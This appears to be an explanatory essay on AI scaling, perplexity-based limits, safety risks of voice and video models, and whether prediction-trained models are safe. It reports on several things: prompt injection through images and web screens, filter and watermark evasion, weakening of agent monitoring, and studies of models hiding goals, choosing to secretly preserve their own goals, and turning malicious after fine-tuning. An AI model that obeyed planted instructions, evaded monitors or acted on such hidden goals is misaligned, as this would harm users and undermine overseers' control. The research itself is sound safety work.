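Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. Their 90% range is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. By the rule above, text would run short somewhere between 3 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers departed from the rule by training small models for longer.

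Developers may have more time than that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these were among the best models in the world. Better methods had let Anthropic lower the loss with less computing, and presumably less data, than older trends would have required.

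Estimates for images and video are much less certain. In another study from 2024, Epoch AI suggested that images, sound and video might triple the data available for training. It estimated that all data together would come to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens in 2030, a fifty-fold range.

A token of video has no standard size, which is part of the difficulty. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute, or about 950 billion seconds a year. Google's Gemini 1.5 used 258 tokens for each second of video, so a year of uploads would be 245 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the whole estimated stock of text. With the finer grid in the earlier Sora example, the same videos would be about 20,000 trillion tokens. Yet if somebody were talking at normal speed in every second of them, the transcripts would add only about 3 trillion tokens of text,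 and nearly everything else in the videos is visual.

How useful a visual token is depends on what the model has to learn. In the mixture experiments, visual tokens ranged from slightly helpful to harmful for predicting text. But a second of video may teach a model more about how a cup tips over than any number of sentences could. So video can't simply replace text as text runs short. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra lists more than a million hours of video, while YouTube users upload about 260 million hours a year, so supply probably doesn't limit how much video OpenAI uses.

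### Perplexity as a speed limit

Until November 2026, the leading companies kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). His argument about compression is similar to Sutskever's. In his view, most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. To improve safety, he proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits. No company would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

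overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. They are for base models, meaning models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and they give the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

| Model or milestone | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
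| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 |

Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. Branwen had said much the same in 2020. The last row of the table is a forecast, but "transformative" is too vague for anyone to score it.

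How soon loss will reach a given level depends heavily on which trend one extends. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

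In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from the curve that pretraining has not stopped improving. The curve also suggests that Sutskever was half right about the years before because, as Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

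The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its text tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the change. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 0.045 higher, enough to offset two years of progress at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve came from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted it, though he noted that OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

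Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test set either. If it is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was about half of the possible improvement. If it is 0.3, the fall was about a quarter.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their view that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They also said a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

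Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped to discover the scaling laws while working with OpenAI. In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He still calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

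He first objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. To support this, he used scores on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, which are reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | — | 127 |
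| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

More pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score ten points above GPT-4o's, while o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. For example, a company could leave most computer code out of pretraining and train the model on it later, so the base model would do badly on a test set of code.

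His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

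Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, quantified the first objection using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% range 35–75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The true effect might be smaller, since companies would put more effort into improvements that the limit didn't restrict.

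Kaplan has the stronger argument about the limit itself, and his best examples are OpenAI's own models. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Companies can also measure loss, unlike ability scores, before a model goes through reinforcement learning, early enough to decide whether to continue. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the newest, from November, has a much lower loss and a clearly higher ability score than the company's best public model. An outsider who saw only the loss would have had good reason to expect a stronger model, but wouldn't have known what it could do.

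OpenAI's test set is text from its own codebase, so the figure that the company's leaders compare to an IQ does not directly measure how well a model predicts images, sound or video. Adding these would not be simple, because different kinds of data have different minimum achievable losses and use different tokenizers, which also affect the loss.

### How forecasts have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion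 in July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasters who expected the trends to continue were more accurate over this period than those who expected them to change. This is some evidence for the loose form of the scaling hypothesis, that more computing keeps bringing more ability. It is weaker evidence that loss predicts particular skills, because few of these forecasters had access to the leading models' losses, and much of the progress in mathematics came from reinforcement learning.

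Revenue and mathematics scores also depend mostly on text and code, so Todd's results are barely relevant to whether predicting images, sound and video makes a model more capable. The few relevant forecasts have a mixed record. Branwen correctly predicted in 2022 that video generation would soon work. But OpenAI's researchers began 2026 expecting models such as Sora to be the best way to develop robots, and by November they were using Astra instead.

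## What safety problems come with models that see, speak and make video?

A text-only chatbot can give dangerous advice or spread false claims. A model that also handles sound and pictures can copy a person's voice or show an event that never happened, and its sound and picture inputs are harder to check than text. OpenAI described many of these problems in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

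### Speaking in the user's voice

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in a voice like the user's without being asked to. In one example The Decoder describes, the model shouted "No!" and then continued its sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

OpenAI has not explained the cause in detail, but a next-token model of sound could easily make this mistake. Its tokens have to encode the speaker's voice as well as the words so that the decoder can rebuild the speech. In most recordings, the current speaker is still speaking a moment later, so continuing in the same voice usually lowers the loss. In a conversation, the model also has to predict whose turn it is. If it assigns some probability to the user continuing, it will occasionally generate the user's next words in the user's voice.

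ChatGPT's normal voices depend on the model's ability to imitate a voice from a sample. According to the GPT-4o system card, the instructions at the start of a conversation include a sample of the chosen voice, and OpenAI trained the model to answer in that voice. A fraudster with a recording of somebody else could use this ability to impersonate them. OpenAI therefore allows only preset voices, which it made with voice actors.

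Training reduces unwanted voice imitation but does not eliminate it, so OpenAI added a classifier that checks the audio as GPT-4o generates it and blocks the output if the speaker does not match the preset voice. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, in English and in other languages. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier disconnects some non-English conversations unnecessarily.

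A perfect catch rate is reassuring, but OpenAI does not say how many recordings it tested. Even if the classifier caught all of 300 deviations, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

### Recognizing people and refusing requests

A model that can imitate a voice can probably also recognize one, which would help somebody identify a stranger from a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the words themselves reveal who it is. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of "four score and seven years ago", whoever reads the line aloud. It should also refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, but may answer cautiously about an accent.

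| Correct behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits properly | 60% | 84% |

GPT-4o's refusals depend partly on how a request is presented. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that the model tended to refuse one test of speaker verification (judging whether two recordings are of the same person) but answered another that was fundamentally the same. This suggests that training taught GPT-4o to decline certain requests without removing its ability to carry them out.

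In OpenAI's tests, refusals that GPT-4o learned in text carried over well to speech. The model gave unsafe answers 5% of the time in text and 7% in synthetic speech, and it answered harmless requests about equally often in both (81% and 82%).

However, clean synthetic speech is an easy test. OpenAI found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. The filters for violent or erotic content check transcripts of conversations, so they miss anything that only the tone conveys.

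### Persuasion and attachment

Some of OpenAI's outside testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive when GPT-4o spoke them with feeling. OpenAI measured how much recordings and conversations changed the political preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. GPT-4o's recordings had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. A week later, little of the effect remained. These results are good evidence that GPT-4o's voice was not unusually persuasive in 2024, but the study did not test later models or months of daily conversation.

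Users may also come to rely on a model emotionally, especially with long use. A voice model that replies at a human pace, remembers personal details and always lets users interrupt may encourage them to treat it as a companion. OpenAI saw early testers use phrases such as "This is our last day together." The company suggested that these relationships might comfort lonely people but also reduce their contact with others, and that a lifelike voice might make users trust false answers more.

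The system card's evidence of users' attachment is a few remarks, with no measure of how common it was or whether it did harm. The countermeasures were also much less developed than those for voice imitation, as OpenAI promised only to study attachment further. A classifier can detect the wrong voice within seconds, but nobody can judge from one sentence whether a friendly conversation is part of an unhealthy habit.

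### Sora and consent

With Sora 2, OpenAI had to protect faces as well as voices. New users of the app recorded their voices and filmed themselves from several angles, then decided who else could put them in videos. OpenAI first called this feature a cameo and later a character. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI said it would not generate videos of public figures from text prompts, and would block videos of other real people unless they had consented through a cameo.

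Many dead people still appeared in Sora videos. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from the police. Users also made videos of Princess Diana, Malcolm X and Kurt Cobain. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

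About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request. Fortune (2025) reports that his daughter Bernice had called the use of his image "demeaning, disjointed". OpenAI argued for free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but accepted that estates should have the final say. The law on this varies by state, and in California heirs control a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death.

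A consent system based on recordings has no obvious way to cover the dead, who can't make them. Giving control to their estates is a sensible substitute, but OpenAI acted on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after they had spread.

Copied characters were another problem from the start. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a feed full of them, including SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler. Within days, Altman said rights holders would have to opt in before characters or likenesses they controlled could appear. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found that the filters were still easy to get around. Filters act on a model's inputs and outputs but don't remove what its parameters encode about a character's appearance.

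Before the launch, OpenAI ran thousands of prompts designed to produce unsafe material through a version of Sora 2 trained to comply, then measured how much of the output its filters stopped.

| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
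| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

These rates are high for deliberately difficult prompts, although a 95.1% rate still lets through 49 of every 1,000 violent videos. More importantly, no category covers copied characters or dead people shown doing things they never did, so the results gave little warning of the problems that drew news coverage after the launch.

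OpenAI later let users make videos from photos of friends and family if they declared that everyone shown had consented (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). It applied stricter filters to these videos, and even stricter ones to images of children. But a declaration is weaker protection than a cameo, because the person in the photo takes no part in the declaration.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day. Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights organization Witness, complained in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) that companies seemed to change course for business reasons, not because of harm. He argued that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they see, whether it is a joke or footage of a war.

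According to the European Commission, an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, began to apply in December 2026.

### How well can people spot synthetic video?

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or cats playing. Each person watched nine real clips and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

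Other studies found similar or lower accuracy. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 viewers were right 60% of the time. They recognized 79% of videos generated from a starting image, but only 43% of those generated from text alone. Runway, which sells a video generator and benefits from showing that its output looks real, reported 57.1% accuracy. *DF26* (2026) found that both people and automatic detectors performed close to chance on videos of public speeches and interviews from seven recent models.

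However, 36 observers in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) reliably picked out synthetic clips. They compared two clips at a time, which is easier than judging one alone. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tests, lets us estimate how much easier. If d′ measures how distinguishable real and synthetic clips are to a viewer with no preference for either answer, then

accuracy with one clip = Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

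accuracy with a pair = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Xue and colleagues measured an average d′ of 0.66, which gives 63% for single clips and 68% for pairs. Comparison therefore explains part of the disagreement, and differences in the clips probably explain more. Someone scrolling through a feed rarely has a matching real clip for comparison.

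Even 62.5% accuracy is less useful outside an experiment. Suppose one clip in 20 in a feed is synthetic, and a viewer judges both real and synthetic clips correctly 62.5% of the time. Among 1,000 clips, the viewer would flag 31 of the 50 synthetic ones and 356 of the 950 real ones, so only 8% of the flagged clips would be synthetic. Greater suspicion alone would mainly make people reject more real footage.

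Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores well on average, but overestimated their rank relative to others by 12.8 percentile points. Those who were too certain of their individual judgments were also more willing to share the videos and more likely to call them human-made. People who rated their AI literacy highly were more overconfident on every measure. The study shows only associations, but it suggests that feeling knowledgeable about AI does little to protect people from being misled.

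Chatbots were worse than people at recognizing AI-generated videos. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), the company NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos based on false claims, removed their watermarks, and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each one. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests.

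### Signatures and watermarks

If people and detectors can't recognize synthetic video from its appearance, companies can mark the video when they generate it. OpenAI added a moving logo and signed metadata to Sora's videos and used its own search tools to trace copies.

Signed metadata follows a standard called C2PA, which OpenAI helps oversee, according to The Verge. The software that makes a video writes a record of how it was made and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the video changes. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the record or the video has changed since.

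The record can be lost because it accompanies the picture instead of being part of it. A website can drop it when converting a video, and somebody who records the screen makes a new file without it. Most real videos have no record either, so a missing one does not show whether a video is real or generated. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file but does not prove that the scene is true.

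An invisible watermark changes the picture itself. In a simple version, a company adds 1 to half of the brightness values in an image and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret pattern. The values range from 0 to 255, so nobody notices the change. To check an image, the company multiplies each value by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and takes the average. For an unmarked image of a million pixels with typical contrast, the average is usually within about 0.05 of zero, while for a marked one it is close to 1.

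Google's SynthID is a more elaborate watermark designed to withstand cropping and other editing. In NewsGuard's five tests, Gemini recognized every image from Google's generator after the visible mark had been removed. But Gemini could not use SynthID to recognize Sora videos, because the tool checks only for Google's mark. Heavy editing can also destroy an invisible watermark, and publishing the full details of a detector makes the watermark easier to remove.

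| Mark | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Any viewer can see the video's origin | Editing tools can remove it |
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file and whether it has changed | Copying or converting the video can discard it |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's model made it | Only a matching detector can read it, and heavy editing can erase it |

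Watermark removal was a problem from the beginning. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three websites that erased the moving logo within seconds. A video without a watermark, showing a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway, received almost 5 million likes on TikTok. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told 404 Media that tools could also easily remove metadata.

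OpenAI may not have applied the marks consistently either. The company said in *Launching Sora responsibly* that every video carried C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a LessWrong user who examined Sora 2 files disputed the metadata claim. The user also wrote that subscribers paying $200 a month were exempt from the rule requiring visible watermarks on downloads.

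Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at Berkeley, told 404 Media that OpenAI used such measures fairly well, but that somebody else would eventually release a model without them. He and Tobac still thought it was worth using watermarks, which stop casual deception and make honest labelling easier. Tobac argued that social media companies should also check videos when users upload them, since a watermark is useful only if somebody looks for it.

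### Words inside pictures

Models that take in images have a different weakness, which OpenAI found in CLIP soon after its release. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some individual units in CLIP's image encoder responded to both a thing and its written name. One unit responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider", and another to piggy banks and to dollar signs. The researchers compared these units with cells in the human brain that respond to a particular person in several forms, such as a photograph and a written name.

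CLIP's training goal probably explains this. Web captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shopfront or book cover, so reading those words helps CLIP match captions to pictures. The contrastive loss does not require CLIP to distinguish an object from a label that names it.

CLIP was easy to mislead with written text. When researchers attached a paper label saying "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person would read the label and still recognize the apple.

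Words in a picture can cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. In a language model that accepts images, they can also work as instructions. The user's request and a photographed sign both enter the same network as vectors, and nothing in the basic transformer marks one as an order and the other as something to describe. Developers have to train the model to make that distinction.

Attacks through images and sound are also harder to defend against than attacks through text, because image and sound values vary almost continuously. Text tokens come from a limited set, and a reader can usually notice a replaced word. A colour image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels has three million values, and each can change slightly without looking different. As with the invisible watermark, many small changes can add up to a large effect on a network's calculations. Defenders can't test every combination, and a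 text-only filter will miss changes that contain no words.

### Agents that read screens

Agents also have this problem when they operate a computer from pictures of its screen. A web page may contain advertisements, comments and messages from strangers, and the agent has to read them without obeying them. GPT-6 Astra is more useful because it reads screens better, but a model can read text accurately and still follow instructions from the wrong source. A mistake can also do more damage than mislabeling an apple, because an agent may be able to send email or spend money.

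In January 2025, OpenAI reported test results for Operator, an early agent that used websites through screenshots. It followed instructions planted on web pages in 23% of test cases, compared with 62% before OpenAI added safeguards. Those figures are old and don't cover every kind of altered image. But even a much lower rate would matter for an agent that works all day. If each hostile page had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have a 63% chance of obeying at least one.

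Developers therefore limit what an agent can do, in addition to training it to ignore planted instructions. They can restrict the agent's access to accounts, have a separate model watch for suspicious behaviour, and require a person to approve purchases and messages. Approval works well for rare, important actions, but a user who has to confirm every click will soon stop reading the requests.

A separate monitor usually checks an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If future models did more of their reasoning in images or internal states instead of words, monitors would have less written reasoning to check.

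## Is a system trained to predict safe by default?

The dangers of voice imitation, fake videos and planted instructions come from a model's abilities and from the people who use or attack it. A model might also pursue aims that nobody gave it. Some researchers have hoped that training by prediction avoids this, because prediction does not seem to require preferences about what happens.

The hope that a system trained to predict is safe by default rests on a difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model is scored on the probabilities it gives to tokens that were already written, and its output cannot change them. If it predicts the word "crash" in an old newspaper, it gets credit for matching the text and none for causing a crash. In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on what an output brings about, such as a pleased user or a program that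 passes its tests, so training can favour an output because of its effects.

We can't infer how a network works from what training rewards, because networks with very different inner workings could earn the same reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several that would fit the pretraining data, including a plain predictive model of the world, an agent that accepts errors now to make later predictions easier, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training.

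"Conditioning Predictive Models" considers it relatively likely that training produces a plain predictor, because a predictor's goal is simple. Once a network has a good model of the world, "predict the next token" takes little extra to specify, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A simpler substitute goal therefore has less of an advantage over prediction than over satisfying human preferences. The comparison is complicated by the fact that a predictor must also represent how events in the world end up as training data. The paper concludes that predictors present the easiest version its authors know of the problem of getting a model to learn the intended goal, but it does not claim that the problem is solved.

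### Whose aims appear in the output?

Before GPT-3, writers on AI safety often discussed three designs: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle that answers questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains the writer Janus's argument, from the 2022 essay *Simulators*, that language models are none of these and are closer to a simulation engine, which can run many different characters without being any of them.

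Suppose a prompt opens a story about a burglar and a detective. To predict the story well, a model must predict what both characters will say and do, although their plans conflict. If such stories usually end with the burglar tripping an alarm, the model will probably write that ending. The goals belong to the characters, and the prompt and training data determine which characters appear. A better predictor can therefore portray a cleverer burglar without adopting the burglar's goals.

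The same reasoning explains why a predictor can't be relied on to tell the truth. It is trained to produce realistic text, and a realistic continuation of a conspiracy forum thread contains more false claims.

This view describes well how text unfolds when people sample from a model, but it does not specify what calculations the network performs. It is also only partly reassuring, because a simulated criminal's plan can do as much harm as a real one's if a program carries out whatever the model writes.

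### When the likeliest text is not the wanted text

Hubinger and colleagues ask how people could get useful research out of a very strong predictor. They compare the training data to the output of cameras pointed at the world. Users condition the model by giving it an observation in the prompt, and it predicts what else the cameras would show. Because users can condition only on observations, they can specify that a document is presented as a proof, but not that the proof is correct.

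In one test, researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend). The model began by explaining that no single solution exists, which is a sensible prediction. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents with this heading, 900 discuss why the problem is hard, 99 offer a wrong solution and one offers a correct one. A perfect predictor would produce the correct solution on average once in 1,000 samples, even if it could work out the solution every time.

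When the researchers improved the prompt by presenting the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote more confidently, as if it had a solution. The new text offered "a comprehensive approach" but stayed general, and the method gave the researchers no way to tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

### Predicting another AI

Asking for more impressive documents creates a further danger. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990 and from a computer by 2022. Similarly, if users ask for research beyond what people are likely to write, the best prediction may be text written by an AI, possibly a hostile one.

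Let a be the probability, according to the predictor, that a hostile and very capable AI already exists and would plant the requested document. Let h be the probability that people write it unaided. The share of predictions that imitate the hostile AI is then roughly

a ÷ (a + h)

With an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for a, the share depends heavily on the request.

| Request | Chance that people write it (h) | Share that imitates a hostile AI |
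|---|---|---|
| A good research paper | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| A major advance | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| A complete solution this year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A predictor can pose this risk without being superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare using such a predictor to taking advice from a person who is trying hard to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests several precautions. Developers could train only on data from before capable AIs existed. Users could run many small research tasks separately instead of feeding each result into the next, since a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. They could also request less advanced work. Each precaution limits what people can get from the predictor, and the researchers accept that conditioning can't safely reach abilities beyond those of any conceivable group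 of people.

The argument depends on real models weighing possible authors in this way, and there is little evidence that they do. One GPT-3.5 model ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but the model had been fine-tuned, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

A prediction can also change what it predicts. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model forecasts a fall in share prices, investors sell, and prices fall.

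Suppose a company's shares have a 10% chance of collapsing if the published forecast is 10%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%. Each forecast gives the correct probability once published, but the average loss is 0.33 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict. If developers choose whichever model has the lower loss after its forecasts are published, they will choose the one whose forecasts cause collapses.

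Pretraining on old text doesn't reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts, but it doesn't penalize this either. The model's predictions can't change text that is already written, so training leaves open how the model will behave when its predictions can affect the outcome. The lack of reward offers some protection, but this weakens if developers keep training new models on web pages that earlier models wrote or influenced.

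### Does text about AI shape how AI behaves?

If a model draws its characters from its training data, stories about hostile AI may affect how it behaves when a prompt calls it an AI. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged it.

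Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

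The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
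|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model was not strongly biased towards bad behaviour. The stories about misaligned AI made little difference, while the good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. This is strong evidence that training text can shape which action a model predicts for an AI assistant. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with a computer, because picking one of two written answers is a much simpler task.

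All the models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The model given bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding the good examples lowered the average score across seven ability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained when the good examples were added only in the last tenth of training.

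The effect may not survive heavier training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test that used the same collection of documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One model received 230,000 documents about misaligned AI. All the models then learned mathematics and coding through supervised examples and reinforcement learning, without safety training that could have hidden the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews mixed evidence from work in this area. One study found that improvements persisted through reinforcement learning, while another found that they tended to disappear during reasoning training and brought no clear benefit in realistic conversations and agent tasks.

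Other researchers are trying to contain bad behaviour instead of removing it. Young and co-workers gave a 120-billion-parameter model documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, marked by a new token, but are aligned otherwise. They report that this can make misalignment generalize selectively.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can be a mild adjustment to a predictor or can almost replace its judgment. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities p(y). If R(y) is the reward for an output y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

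q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp[R(y) ÷ β]

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward as evidence, which is why Hubinger and colleagues count such training as a form of conditioning. Suppose a flattering reply has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all other replies have a reward of 0. Training raises the probability of the flattering reply to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1, so the original predictor has little influence when the penalty is weak.

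Even a small amount of later training can change much more than the behaviour in the training examples. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. They explain that writing such code unprompted suggests a malicious character. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broader change does not appear.

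In another experiment, post-training distorted a model's predictions. The text described a user about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would calculate a probability with dice, one of its preferred tasks. If it landed tails, Claude would help to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, so a good predictor should have given heads and tails about equal chances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while the same model before post-training usually stayed near 50%.

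The bias here was towards a harmless task, but the model's account of the world had still shifted towards what its assistant character would prefer. The experiment covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the shift came from reinforcement learning.

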